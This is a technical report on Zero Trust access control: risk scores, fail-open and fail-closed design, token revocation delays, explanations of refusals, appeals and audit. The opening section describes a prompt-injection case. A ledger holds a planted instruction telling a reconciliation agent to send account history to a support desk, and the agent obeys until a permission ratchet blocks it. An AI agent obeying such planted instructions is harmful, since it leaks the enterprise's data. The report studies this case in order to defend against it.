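Silverlock proposes giving the agent less power to misuse, so that judging intent matters less. He writes that inferred intent can inform a decision, but an attacker can influence that inference through the same text that influences the agent. In his model, a person defines in advance what each type of task may access. Each run gets a temporary credential for those resources, limited further by the permissions of the person or system that starts it. During the run, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet can remove permissions but never add any.

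His example is an agent that compares a payment company's report with two of the enterprise's ledgers every night:

1. The agent starts with permission to fetch the report, read the two ledgers, contact the payment company's support desk and post a summary to the finance team.
2. It fetches the report, which counts as protected data. Before the agent receives it, the system withdraws access to the payment company and its support desk.
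3. The agent reads the ledgers. One contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support request.
4. The agent obeys and tries to contact the support desk. The system refuses, because that permission is gone.
5. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and totals in a fixed format with no free text.

No model has to recognise the planted instruction, and the outcome doesn't depend on how persuasive that instruction is. The agent's history can only reduce its permissions, whereas a baseline that adapts to behaviour lets a patient intruder gradually widen what counts as normal. A task that needs a lost permission has to start again as a new task with fresh authorisation.

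Silverlock describes an architecture and reports no measurements of it. He acknowledges that the ratchet will also block harmless work, especially while the categories of protected data are coarse. It cannot prevent a leak through a destination that remains approved or a connection that bypasses the controls. Google's approach and his can also work together, since a reasoning engine has less to judge if the agent can do less. (The next section deals with fixed limits around a score more generally.)

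An agent that serves several people poses a problem that neither a ratchet nor a better model solves. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. An agent in their shared workspace summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can open, and Bob then asks it a question. The agent leaks the figures if it uses what it obtained for Alice, but it is less useful to her if it uses only what both may see. Silverlock suggests labelling every piece of information with the permissions under which the agent obtained it, and checking those labels before each answer. He knows of no widely used system that does this from start to finish.

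## How can access stay safe when the score is wrong, late or missing?

Silverlock's Trust Ratchet limits an AI agent without relying on a correct judgement of the agent's behaviour. Fixed limits can do the same for people, but the protection depends on how the trust algorithm combines those limits with the score.

### Required checks and summed points

One design makes the score one of several conditions:

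access = static policy permits it AND the device is safe AND the risk score is below the threshold

This design grants only requests that the static policy would also have granted. If the model misses an attack, the attacker gets no more access than the static policy allows the account. The alternative is an additive score.

Suppose a thief has the HR employee's password and opens the staff database from a laptop that is missing a year of security updates. Her job entitles her account to read staff records. He keeps to her usual hours, city and request rate. With invented points, the two designs treat him like this:

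| Evidence | Summed points (80 of 120 needed) | Required checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct password | 30 of 30 | Passed |
| Usual hours, city and request rate | 60 of 60 | Passed (low risk score) |
| Safe device | 0 of 30 | Failed |
| Result | 90 points, so access | Refusal |

Bradatsch and colleagues call this effect trust compensation, and their second algorithm prevents it by using separate scores. They apply similar reasoning to the server. An up-to-date application does not make up for an outdated operating system, so their formula lets such risks accumulate instead of averaging them.

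A sum can enforce a required check if that check's weight is large enough. In the example, the maximum score is 40 points above the threshold, so the system would always refuse an unsafe device if a safe one were worth more than 40 points. A later change can remove this protection by accident. Suppose a safe device is worth 45 points and an engineer adds a new signal worth 15 without changing the threshold. The maximum is now 55 points above the threshold, so an unsafe device can be accepted if the other signals score high enough. A written condition that requires a safe device would prevent this.

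Requiring every check to pass can also lock out more legitimate users, because a mistake in any one check is enough to refuse a request. If the device check wrongly refuses 1 per cent of legitimate requests and the score wrongly refuses 2 per cent, the two together wrongly refuse between 2 and 3 per cent.

Their protection is also only as good as the static policy. Rose and colleagues point out that someone with an HR employee's credentials and company laptop may still be able to open the employee database. They expect attackers to focus on accounts that have access to what the attackers want. A static policy can reduce the damage by limiting how much data an account can use, as well as what it is permitted to do. For instance, it could require a second person's approval for access to more than 100 staff records a day, even when the risk score is low.

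### When a low risk score removes a challenge

The logic changes if a low risk score can replace a proof of identity:

access = static policy permits it AND (the risk score is low OR the user passes a challenge)

*Beyond Zero* foresees such a step for users who appear at their usual time and place. To see its effect, suppose 1,000 attackers have a victim's password and imitate her behaviour. Suppose also that 160 of them get a low risk score, about the share of simulated mimicry attacks that EAZTF missed, and that one attacker in 20 can pass the challenge, whatever his score.

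| Use of the score | Attackers who get in |
|---|---|
| No score, challenge at every login | 50 |
| Challenge at every login, refusal if the risk score is high | 8 |
| Challenge only if the risk score is high | 202 |

In the last row, 160 attackers face no challenge and 42 of the others pass theirs, so four times as many get in as with no score. A stronger challenge helps little. If no attacker could pass it, the first two numbers would drop to zero, but the third would still be 160.

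Letting a low risk score remove a challenge can be acceptable for the staff calendar, where a challenge at every login would annoy people for little benefit, but it probably isn't for payroll. The enterprise can use the static policy to list the resources for which a low score may never remove a challenge.

### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes there is no score because a signal, the model or the whole policy engine is unavailable. A system fails open if it grants the requests that it cannot assess, and fails closed if it refuses them. Either choice can do serious harm:

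| | Failing open | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll database | A thief could copy salaries or redirect wages to his own bank account | Payroll staff cannot work, and everyone gets paid late if the outage falls on the wrong day |
| Hospital record | Unauthorised people could read or alter a patient's history | A doctor may not see an allergy before prescribing a drug |

Payroll can wait a few hours on most days, so it should usually fail closed, with a manual procedure for the days just before payment. In a hospital, a delay of minutes can injure someone, so staff should still be able to read a current patient's record, with a review afterwards. Exporting thousands of records can fail closed.

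The choice between failing open and failing closed matters more in Zero Trust because every access request goes through the policy engine. To reduce the risk of an outage, Rose and colleagues suggest running the enforcement components in a properly secured cloud or in several locations. They add that this does not eliminate the risk, since a hosting provider can take the policy engine offline by accident. An attacker can also block traffic from one branch office or one employee. If the system fails open, attackers have a reason to cause such outages.

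If only the score is missing, required checks give the enterprise an option between blocking all requests and ignoring the missing score. The static policy and the device check still work, and the enterprise can demand a security key in place of the score. In a total outage, the enforcement point can apply these checks only if it holds its own copy of the rules.

A missing signal can also change the result without anyone noticing. In EAZTF's example, the login through Tor had a risk score of 87.3, and about 19 of those points came from the address's reputation. If the reputation service were down and the system counted the missing value as zero, the score would drop to about 68. The system would then issue a challenge instead of restricting the session at once. In a trust score, the same zero would count against the user.

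Microsoft's login service, Entra, by default fails open when a user logs in from an allowed internet address but reaches Exchange, the email service, from a forbidden one. This can happen because company networks often route traffic in several ways. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, Entra then issues a one-hour pass that suspends the address check at Exchange, so that people can keep working. Administrators with a stable network can choose a strict mode without this exception.

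### Emergency accounts

A system that fails closed can lock out the administrators who would have to repair it. Rose and colleagues warn that the first version of a Zero Trust policy may deny administrators the access they need. An emergency account, often called a break-glass account, lets them in without a risk score. It should not depend on the login service or phone network that may have failed.

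The exemption makes such an account very attractive to thieves. A learned score could not protect it well, because an account that nobody uses has no baseline. A simple rule works better. Every login should alert several people at once, because the normal number of logins is zero. The enterprise can also limit the account to repairing the access system, without permission to read payroll or patient data. Keeping two accounts, with their security keys in separate safes, guards against the loss of one. Someone has to test both regularly and replace the credentials after each use.

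Hospitals need a version of this for individual records. The doctor declares an emergency, gives a reason and sees the record immediately, and a reviewer checks the case later. This works only if such declarations are rare. If doctors have to make one every day because the ordinary rules are too strict, reviewers will struggle to spot misuse among hundreds of legitimate cases.

### How long does a stolen session stay open?

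A correct score can still arrive too late. The delay between a suspicious event and the end of the attacker's access is the time it takes to collect the evidence, calculate the score and revoke the session.

The system has to keep collecting data until the behaviour becomes unusual. If the HR employee normally opens up to 30 records a day, a thief's first 30 look normal. Calculating the score is usually quick. In tests by Bradatsch and colleagues, a complete decision took about 0.3 seconds when the system had to fetch every signal from a database, and 0.13 seconds when the signals were already in memory.

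Withdrawing access can take much longer. After a login, the user's program receives an access token, a signed pass with an expiry time. The service that accepts the token checks the signature itself without asking the login service again, so a stolen token keeps working until it expires, even if an administrator disables the account. In Entra this can take up to 90 minutes, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis by the German security company ERNW. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes but found that they made services less reliable without removing the risk. The service could instead check with the login service every time a token is used, but ERNW reports that Microsoft considers this too expensive.

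Two standards also let systems warn each other of problems. Under the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, the system that learns of a problem (the transmitter) sends a security message to the systems that rely on its information (the receivers). The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages about changes to a session, such as its revocation. Receivers can use these messages to reduce access for users, devices and sessions (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, 2025). The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced the final versions of both standards in September 2025, but the common profile for using them across different companies' products is not yet final. In September 2026 the working group decided to revise the draft profile and restart its review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile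 Final Specification*, 2026).

Microsoft's own system follows CAEP. ERNW triggered each kind of event three times at four Microsoft services and checked every ten seconds whether a token still worked:

| Change | Delay according to Microsoft | Delay measured by ERNW |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a forbidden internet address | None | None |
| Disabled account, new password or revoked login | Up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds at SharePoint and Teams, up to 5 minutes at Exchange |
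| High risk score for the user | Up to 15 minutes | Often 2 to 5 minutes, even at the faster services |
| New access policy or group membership | Up to a day, sometimes 2 hours | Not measured |

Three trials give only a rough idea of the typical delay, but the order of the delays is informative. The address check works at once because it is a fixed rule that the service applies itself. The risk score was the slowest because Entra has to calculate it before sending a notification. Microsoft states that SharePoint does not support this event, which seems to conflict with ERNW's summary, so an enterprise should test SharePoint's response before relying on it.

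Most services do not receive these messages. ERNW found support in 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources it could check. Even for those 33, the program that requests a token decides whether Entra can revoke it early. A thief who has stolen a refresh token, the longer-lived credential that programs use to obtain new access tokens, can therefore request access tokens that Entra cannot revoke early. Binding the refresh token to the victim's device prevents this.

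Microsoft also lets revocable tokens last for up to 28 hours, on the grounds that events now end sessions when necessary. ERNW saw this longer lifetime at only seven of the 33 resources. Longer-lived tokens need fewer renewals, which makes a service more resilient, as Microsoft explains in its guide to the Power Platform. But if a token theft triggers none of the events, the thief could have more than a day to use the token. An administrator can bring the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

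The intruder in EAZTF's example made 847 requests an hour. If each request opened one staff record, he would see about 70 records in five minutes and 1,270 in 90 minutes. He would need about six hours to see all the records in a database of 5,000. A fixed limit of 100 records a day would stop him after about seven minutes, before some of the slower revocation messages arrived.

Faster messages also spread mistakes faster. Cloudflare can use Shared Signals to send its risk information to Okta, which provides a single login for many applications. Bartolomeo and colleagues present this as a way to restrict a risky user at login as well. A user whom Cloudflare wrongly marks as risky could then lose access to applications that Cloudflare does not protect.

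### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

A mass false alarm affected Microsoft customers at Easter 2025. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes one case, in which a component of Entra invalidated an account's existing logins at 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April. Entra listed the account as risky because of "leaked credentials", and its owner could no longer sign in to Teams. Other organisations reported that several of their accounts were blocked. Microsoft's page for service faults did not mention the problem.

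The article reproduces an explanation that Microsoft's support staff later sent customers. On 18 April the company noticed that it had been logging the refresh tokens of a small percentage of users, instead of only information about the tokens. It invalidated these tokens as a precaution, which "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might have been compromised. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had misused the tokens. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* includes a spokesperson's confirmation of the mistaken alerts. It also quotes a user who had received the error code for a conditional access policy, the kind of rule an enterprise uses to decide how to respond to a risky login.

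Microsoft's explanation does not involve a learned model. The company attributes the alerts to the invalidation procedure but does not explain how the procedure led to them. The dates are also inconsistent, because Microsoft places the alerts on 20 April, a day after the lockout reported in the article.

The incident is still relevant to learned scores, because even a perfectly accurate model would not have helped if its input included the false alert. It also shows a limit of the false-alarm rates in earlier sections, which don't measure whether false alarms happen all at once. A help desk that can handle 20 lockouts a day cannot handle 2,000 in one morning. Required checks don't prevent such lockouts, because the system refuses access if even one check fails.

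The effect of the alert depended on the response, however. The article says a leaked password is a minor problem for an account with a strong second proof of identity. The owner of such an account got back in by resetting the password without help. An enterprise that answers such alerts with a challenge and a forced password change would lose some working time, but one that only refuses access needs an administrator to deal with each account.

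Restoring access can also take longer than removing it. Microsoft says that when an administrator re-enables a disabled account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to register the change and Exchange takes 35 to 40. The accounts in this incident were marked as risky, not disabled, so their delays may have been different.

### Trials, caps and rollback

Rose and colleagues recommend introducing Zero Trust with a low-risk process. A purchasing system that a known group uses is a better place to start than email, which everyone needs. They also suggest a reporting-only mode, in which the system grants most requests and administrators compare the logs with what the new policy would have decided. The system should still enforce basic rules in this mode, such as refusing anyone who fails the second proof of identity.

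For a learned score, such a trial gives a good estimate of false alarms, because the enterprise can count them while disrupting hardly anyone. It reveals little about missed attacks, which look like ordinary work in the log. A trial in May also does not cover year-end accounting. Because nobody sees a challenge, the enterprise does not learn how many people would fail one.

The next step is to use the score in access decisions for a small group. The number of people in the group matters more than the number of requests, because false alarms tend to affect the same users repeatedly. Suppose a new model locks out one employee in 100, perhaps those who use dictation software. A random group of 100 employees has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them, and a group of 300 has a 5 per cent chance. The enterprise can reduce the risk of missing affected users by deliberately including night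 workers, frequent travellers and people who use assistive technology.

A cap on automatic refusals limits the damage from errors that the trial did not reveal. An enterprise that normally blocks 20 accounts a day could let the score block at most 20 in any hour. Beyond that, the system would ask for a security key instead and call an administrator. If it let people in without this check, an attacker could set off hundreds of alarms on other accounts to reach the cap and then log in unhindered. The static policy should also stay in force. In a real mass attack, the cap would delay some justified refusals, which is tolerable if most employees have security keys.

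Rollback means returning to the previous version of the model, along with its own threshold and baselines, since a score of 60 may mean something different in the new version. Accounts that the faulty model has blocked stay blocked until someone clears them, and its wrong refusals remain in the training data unless someone removes them. According to Microsoft, a changed access policy can take up to a day to reach Exchange and SharePoint unless an administrator also revokes the affected users' sessions. An enterprise should therefore rehearse a rollback and time it. Rose and colleagues require a log of every change to the policy engine's configuration, which administrators can also use to see what they have to undo.

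People can decide some of the uncertain cases, but only a few. Nearly all the requests they see will be harmless, so they will probably start approving them by habit. Human review makes more sense for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as exporting the whole payroll or changing the bank account that receives someone's wages. A manager who gets ten such requests a month can phone the employee before approving each one. Until she approves it, the system can grant read-only access.

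## How can a refusal be explained to the person refused?

Alice is travelling for work with a new laptop that her company has not yet registered. When she tries to open the code repository, the policy engine gives her request a risk score of 90 out of 100 and refuses it. At least four people may now want an explanation, and each needs a different one:

| Person | Question | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
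| Alice | What can I do now? | A step that will work, such as using a registered device |
| Help desk | Should we override the refusal? | Facts that staff can check, such as her travel dates |
| Engineer | Does the system need fixing? | The contribution of each signal, here and in similar cases |
| Auditor | Did the system follow its rules? | The inputs, score, threshold and model version at the time |

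If a static policy caused the refusal, the system can find the reason in the rules. *Euclid-MCP* (2026) describes a logical reasoning tool that can explain that an intern may not deploy code because the intern's role covers only reading code and running tests, and inherits nothing from a role that may deploy. To explain why someone opened a record, *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) recommends yes-or-no reasons, such as whether the patient had an appointment with the doctor who opened the file, because probabilities are hard to interpret. A learned score comes with no such reason, so researchers have developed methods to extract one.

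### Dividing the score among the signals

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. The players are the signals, and the winnings are the difference between this request's score and the average score. The contribution of signal *i* is:

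φ(*i*) = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / [*d* × C(*d* − 1, |*S*|)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the model's average score when the signals in *S* have this request's values and the others vary as they do in a set of background data. The number of signals is *d*, and C(*d* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of the same size as *S* that leave out *i*. SHAP sets the signals to this request's values one at a time, records how much each changes the average score, and averages each signal's changes over every possible order.

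Suppose Alice's model has only two signals and gives these risk scores, with a challenge from 50 and a refusal from 80:

| | Usual country | Unfamiliar country |
|---|---|---|
| Registered device | 10 | 30 |
| Unregistered device | 20 | 90 |

In the background data, one request in five comes from an unregistered device and one in five from an unfamiliar country, independently of each other. The four averages are then:

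- Neither signal known: 0.64 × 10 + 0.16 × 20 + 0.16 × 30 + 0.04 × 90 = 18
- Only the device known: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 34
- Only the country known: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42
- Both known: 90

| Order | Device adds | Country adds |
|---|---|---|
| Device first | 34 − 18 = 16 | 90 − 34 = 56 |
| Country first | 90 − 42 = 48 | 42 − 18 = 24 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 32 | 40 |

The two SHAP values add up to 72, the difference between Alice's score of 90 and the average of 18. The first table shows that with a registered device her score would have been 30, and the system would have let her in. Subtracting the device's SHAP value of 32 from her score gives the wrong answer, 58, which would still mean a challenge. SHAP values compare her request with an average one and don't predict what happens if she changes something.

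The values also don't show that the combination of signals caused the refusal, since neither signal alone would even have led to a challenge. *Explaining Outliers using Isolation Forest and Shapley Interactions* (Visser, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives pairs of signals their own contribution. With this method, the device accounts for 16 points, the country for 24 and the combination for 32. The researchers also tested how well each method picked out the two chemical elements known to distinguish one type of glass. SHAP scored 0.84 and the version with pairs 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

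Results also depend on the background data, which SHAP lets the user choose. If Alice's company used data from its sales team, half of whose requests come from unfamiliar countries, the device would account for 38 points and the country for 25. The main reason for her refusal would change from the country to the device, even though the model, the request and the score stayed the same. An enterprise should therefore fix the background data in advance and record which data it used. Otherwise, somebody could choose the data that make a refusal look most reasonable.

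### A simple model around one request

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that can explain any classifier without looking inside it. LIME creates variations of the refused request, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Variations close to the original usually count for more in the fit, because the sum only has to be accurate near this request. The signals with the largest weights in the sum are the explanation.

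LIME's explanation depends on how much importance it gives to variations that are less similar to the original request. If LIME gave equal importance to all four combinations in Alice's example, the fitted weights would be 35 points for the device and 45 for the country. If it ignored the combination that differs from her request in both signals, the weights would be 60 and 70. With more signals, LIME has to draw a random sample of variations, so a second run can give different weights for the same refusal. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this uncertainty. An enterprise can run LIME several times and report only the reasons that recur.

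A dishonest operator could also deceive LIME. The artificial variations LIME generates may look unlike real requests, so a system could recognise them and score them with a harmless model, while a different model decides the real cases.

### "From a registered device, this would have been allowed"

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. It suits Alice better than a list of contributions because it shows her what she can do to get access. In her example, either using a registered device or waiting until she is home would be enough.

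A suggested change has to be one the person refused can make. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) arranges written access rules in a tree and gives each attribute a number that reflects how hard it is to change. Completing a training course is rated 20, for instance, and a new role 80. From the point where a request failed, it searches for easy changes that would get the request approved. On a small healthcare policy, it found such changes for every refused request, with an average of 1.4 per request.

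One of the paper's examples shows why a system should test its advice. An HR manager with medium clearance is refused access, and the search ranks a move to the finance department as the best remedy. Under the three rules printed with the example, a finance manager with medium clearance would also be refused. Even if the rules allowed access, few people would change departments to open a file.

A true reason can also be useless if it is only one of several. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family refused public housing in the United States. A language model correctly explains that the family's assets exceed the limit, but the family also owns a suitable home, which separately disqualifies it. It would therefore be refused again after reducing its assets. Likewise, an employee who is told only that their laptop lacks updates would be refused again after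 installing them if they had also missed a required course.

Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of written rules, four of them for access control. In six of the seven sets, when a refusal had several reasons, resolving only one of them would not reverse the decision in at least 95 per cent of cases. For refusals with several reasons, the most capable models cited facts that could reverse the decision 92 to 99 per cent of the time, and the smallest models did so 23 to 70 per cent of the time. Asking the models for every applicable rule helped the weaker ones considerably.

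Those figures count an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cites would change the decision, even if it doesn't say which change. When 13 of the models wrote for the person refused, between 8 and 56 per cent of their explanations contained advice that worked exactly as written. Checking whether the reasons were true did not identify the useless explanations. A strong language model was much better at identifying them when asked whether acting on the explanation would change the decision.

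The tests covered only fixed rules, but the remedy also applies to learned scores. Before showing Alice any advice, the policy engine can score her request with the suggested change and confirm that it would pass. The new score should be well below the threshold, since a request that would score 49 today may score 51 tomorrow if another signal changes.

### Which model does EAZTF explain?

EAZTF, the framework proposed in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, stores an explanation with every decision. Pandey and colleagues argue that an engineer dealing with a blocked software installation at 2 a.m. needs to know which signal caused the block. However, they apply SHAP to XGBoost, which is not part of the risk score formula and which the paper elsewhere calls a benchmark. The explanations therefore appear to describe a model that has no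 part in the decision.

That formula is a simple sum, so its terms already show how the score was reached. The next table compares the reconstructed points for the Tor login that scored 87.3 with the paper's SHAP values.

| Signal | Points in the risk score | SHAP value for XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation of the address | 19.4 | +0.31 |
| Login time | 18.0 | +0.27 |
| Rate of requests | 17.0 | +0.22 |
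| Failed logins | 12.0 | +0.15 |
| Device | 9.2 | +0.18 |
| Sensitivity of the resource | 5.0 | +0.10 |
| Country | 4.0 | +0.09 |
| Session length | 0 | −0.04 |
| Isolation Forest | 2.7 | none |
| Total | 87.3 | +1.28 |

The order is nearly the same, except that SHAP ranks the device above the failed logins. The points are more useful because they are in the same unit as the thresholds. An engineer can use the points, but not the SHAP values, to see that a fully trusted device would have lowered the score to about 78, which would have led to a challenge instead of a restriction.

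The SHAP values, which total 1.28, cannot be a breakdown of the risk score. According to SHAP's documentation, the values and the model's average output must add up to its output for the request. The average risk score would then have to be about 86 out of 100, which is too high because normal activity makes up 60 per cent of the records and averages 22.3. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average would have to be negative.

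The values may instead be log-odds, the usual output of an XGBoost classifier. In that case, the eight signals together multiply the baseline odds by only about 3.6, which is surprisingly little for such a blatant attack. The top three values also match the averages for the whole dataset to two decimal places. That could be a coincidence, or the table may show typical values instead of a calculation for this event.

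SHAP's method for trees can explain the Isolation Forest, although Pandey and colleagues believe it cannot and use LIME instead. SHAP's *Release notes* list support for the Isolation Forest in scikit-learn, the software library that EAZTF uses, from November 2019. Visser and colleagues explain that the method works because an Isolation Forest has the same structure as other tree-based models. Each signal's contribution is the number of cuts by which it shortens or lengthens the path. *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* (2020) reports that DIFFI, one of the methods designed for Isolation Forests, is as effective as SHAP and needs much less computation. EAZTF needs one of these methods only for its small Isolation Forest term.

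### What does 91.4 per cent agreement prove?

Pandey and colleagues compared two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, on 500 high-risk decisions. The three most important signals were the same under both methods in 91.4 per cent of cases, which the researchers consider strong evidence of consistency. The results differed mainly where SHAP gave the device and the request rate almost equal values.

But LIME explained the Isolation Forest and SHAP explained XGBoost, so the comparison mixes differences between the methods with differences between the models. High agreement is also easy to reach if most simulated attacks share the same conspicuous signals. If address, login time and request rate were SHAP's top three in 91.4 per cent of cases, a program that listed those three for every request would agree with SHAP just as often. The paper does not compare its result with such a fixed list.

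An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system reached its decision. Two methods can produce the same explanation without either being faithful, so a better test than comparing them is to change the signal identified as decisive and recalculate the risk score. If the score hardly changes, the explanation is wrong. EAZTF could run this test on every stored decision, because its formula takes almost no time to compute.

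### Do explanations help people decide correctly?

Ribeiro and colleagues report experiments in which people used LIME's explanations to choose between models, improve a poor one and identify why a model should not be trusted. These results support giving explanations to engineers. The help desk has a different task because it must decide whether a particular refusal was a mistake.

An explanation can also persuade people without making their judgments more accurate, as may have happened with GPT-4o's reasons in Groschupp and colleagues' study of app permissions. Help desk staff could defer to a list of numbers because it looks precise.

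Pandey and colleagues do not report testing their explanations on analysts. An enterprise could run such a test on past refusals whose correct outcome it knows, showing half of the staff the explanation and the other half only the raw signals, such as the address and login time. If the first group did not make more correct decisions, the explanations would not be worth showing to the help desk, even if they were faithful.

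### Reasons that help an attacker

The person refused may be an intruder, who could learn from an exact explanation what to change. In EAZTF's example, he could see from the score breakdown that he would remove about 41 points by connecting from the victim's country, during her working hours, through an IP address with a clean reputation. His score would then drop to about 46, too low to trigger a challenge.

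Keeping the details secret is only a partial defence, because an attacker can also learn them by testing the system from the outside, as Wiefling and colleagues did with login services. Secrecy still slows an attacker down, since each attempt takes time and may raise an alarm. Arunkumar accepts that naming every reason can help someone probe an access system, but argues that people refused a public benefit should be told all the reasons, or at least that more than one applies. An employee who cannot work has a similar interest in knowing the reasons, though she can usually ask the help desk.

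Chowdary and Sural measured what partial disclosure costs legitimate users. They hid a growing share of the conditions in a synthetic policy and ruled out any advice that would have revealed a hidden one:

| Conditions hidden | Refusals for which the system still found advice |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100% |
| 30% | 82% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% or more | 0% |

A company can therefore keep some conditions secret and still help users almost as much, but if it hides too many, they get no help. The exact figures would differ for another policy, and a company would choose which conditions to hide based on their sensitivity.

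The reasons a refusal message gives should depend on how hard the remedy would be for an attacker. "Use a registered laptop or your security key" helps Alice and is of little use to a thief who has neither. Saying that the IP address has a poor reputation mostly helps the thief, who can rent another one. The message doesn't have to name the signal that raised the score, as long as the step it recommends will work.

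Another option is to delay the detailed reasons. The system tells Alice immediately what to do next, but gives her the full explanation only after she proves her identity with a security key or back at the office. If the request came from a thief, the explanation then reaches the real Alice and alerts her to the theft. The system should not send the explanation to her work email before she proves her identity, because someone who has her password may be reading it. A delay does not protect against a dishonest employee, who can pass any identity check, so the signals used to detect insiders may have to remain confidential even after the check.

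### An appeal that can reverse the decision

Pandey and colleagues say that EAZTF's explanations allow security teams to contest refusals, but they describe no procedure for doing so. An explanation is of little use to Alice if nobody has the authority to act on it. In her case, an effective appeal could work like this:

1. The refusal message gives a reference number and a way to reach the help desk without logging in.
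2. The help desk verifies her identity with a security key, or by calling her manager on a number from the staff directory. A plausible story is not enough.
3. A reviewer looks at the signals behind the score and compares them with outside evidence, such as the travel booking and the order for the new laptop. Looking only at the score would just repeat the model's judgement.
4. The reviewer grants access to the repository for the rest of the day. This overrides the learned score but no required check, so if the static policy demands a registered device, someone has to register the laptop first.
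5. The company corrects the cause. It updates the device list, marks the refusal as a mistake in the training data and notifies any other system that received the high score.

Without the last step, Alice would be refused again the next day. The correction also has to reach every service, which can take longer than the original refusal did, as the delays at Microsoft showed.

The deadline for deciding an appeal should be shorter when the refusal does more harm. A reversal after three days doesn't help someone who must run the payroll tonight, so the help desk needs a person on duty who can grant limited access during the review. Each override should expire automatically and appear in a log that a second person checks, because an attacker who deceives the help desk bypasses the risk scoring.

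The share of refusals reversed on appeal is an unreliable measure of the error rate, because some people give up or ask a colleague to open the file instead of appealing. A low share may also mean either that the refusals were right or that reviewers routinely confirm the model's decisions. To find out which, the enterprise can add a few refusals it knows to be wrong to the reviewers' caseload and count how many they reverse.

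## How can the decisions be audited, and what does the law require?

Decisions are reviewed on appeal only if someone complains, and nobody complains about being given access they should not have had. An auditor needs to be able to pick any decision, months later, and work out how the policy engine reached it. In the design by Rose and colleagues, the policy engine logs each decision as approved or denied. An auditor can count refusals from that record but cannot work out how the engine reached any of them.

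### What the record of one decision must contain

To replay a decision, the auditor feeds the stored signals into the model version that produced the original score and compares the new score with the stored one. The table shows a replay of Alice's request, which came from a new laptop abroad and scored 90. The times, version numbers and later changes are invented.

| Entry | Alice's record | What happens if it is missing |
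|---|---|---|
| Signals as received | Unregistered device, unfamiliar country | The auditor looks the laptop up today, finds it registered and calculates a score of 30, which means access |
| Age of each signal | Device list copied at 06:00, country determined at 09:14 | If someone registered the laptop at 08:30, the auditor can't tell that an outdated list caused the refusal |
| Model version | 7 | Version 8 gives the same signals a score of 75, which means a challenge |
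| Policy version | 12 | Version 13 requires a registered device, so the refusal seems to come from a fixed rule |
| Score | 90 | The auditor has nothing to compare the replay with |
| Threshold | Refusal from 80 | The company has since raised it to 95, so a score of 90 now means a challenge |
| Response | Refused at 09:14 | A faulty enforcement point could have let her in without anyone noticing |
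| Override | Help desk granted access from 10:02 until midnight, with a name and reason | Her visit to the repository at 10:05 looks like a break-in |

With most of these gaps, the replay still runs but produces a plausible wrong answer, so the auditor may report a fault that never occurred or miss a real one.

A version number is useful only if someone has kept the model or rules it refers to. Rose and colleagues say that the policy engine can generate access policies itself. If it does, there may be no administrator with a copy.

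To reproduce a score that depends on past behaviour, an auditor also needs the baseline as it stood at the time. When the thief who made a new country look familiar by passing a challenge first logged in from there, the login scored 8.4. An auditor who replays that login against the updated baseline gets about 0.17 and wrongly concludes that the system should not have challenged him. Saving a complete baseline with every request would take a lot of storage, but the enterprise can instead save each change and rebuild the baseline for any moment.

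Replay works poorly for language models, which often give different answers to the same request. For these models, the record should include the input text and the full answer, so that the auditor can at least judge whether the answer followed from the input.

An intruder who controls the policy engine has reason to alter its log. The enterprise can send records to separate storage where the policy engine can add entries but not change them. Each entry can also contain a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If the intruder changes or deletes an entry, the hash in the next one no longer matches the entry before it, unless the intruder can recalculate all the later hashes.

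Even a perfect replay confirms only that the system followed its own rules. An auditor has to examine many decisions to find out whether those rules let in attackers or shut out legitimate users.

### How many allowed requests must someone review?

The example of selective labels showed why an enterprise has to review a random sample of allowed requests. The necessary size depends on how rare missed attacks are. If a share *p* of the allowed requests are attacks, a sample of *n* includes at least one with this probability:

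P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a probability of 95 per cent, *n* has to be about 3 / *p*:

| Attacks among allowed requests | Requests to review | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

These figures are for a log much larger than the sample. If a log of a million allowed requests contained one attack, reviewers would have to check 950,000 of them for the same chance of finding it.

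They also assume that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they recognise half, the sample has to be twice as large.

By the same arithmetic, reviewers who find no attack in 1,000 requests can rule out only attack rates above about 1 in 330, with 95 per cent confidence. A month with 100,000 allowed requests could still include 300 missed attacks.

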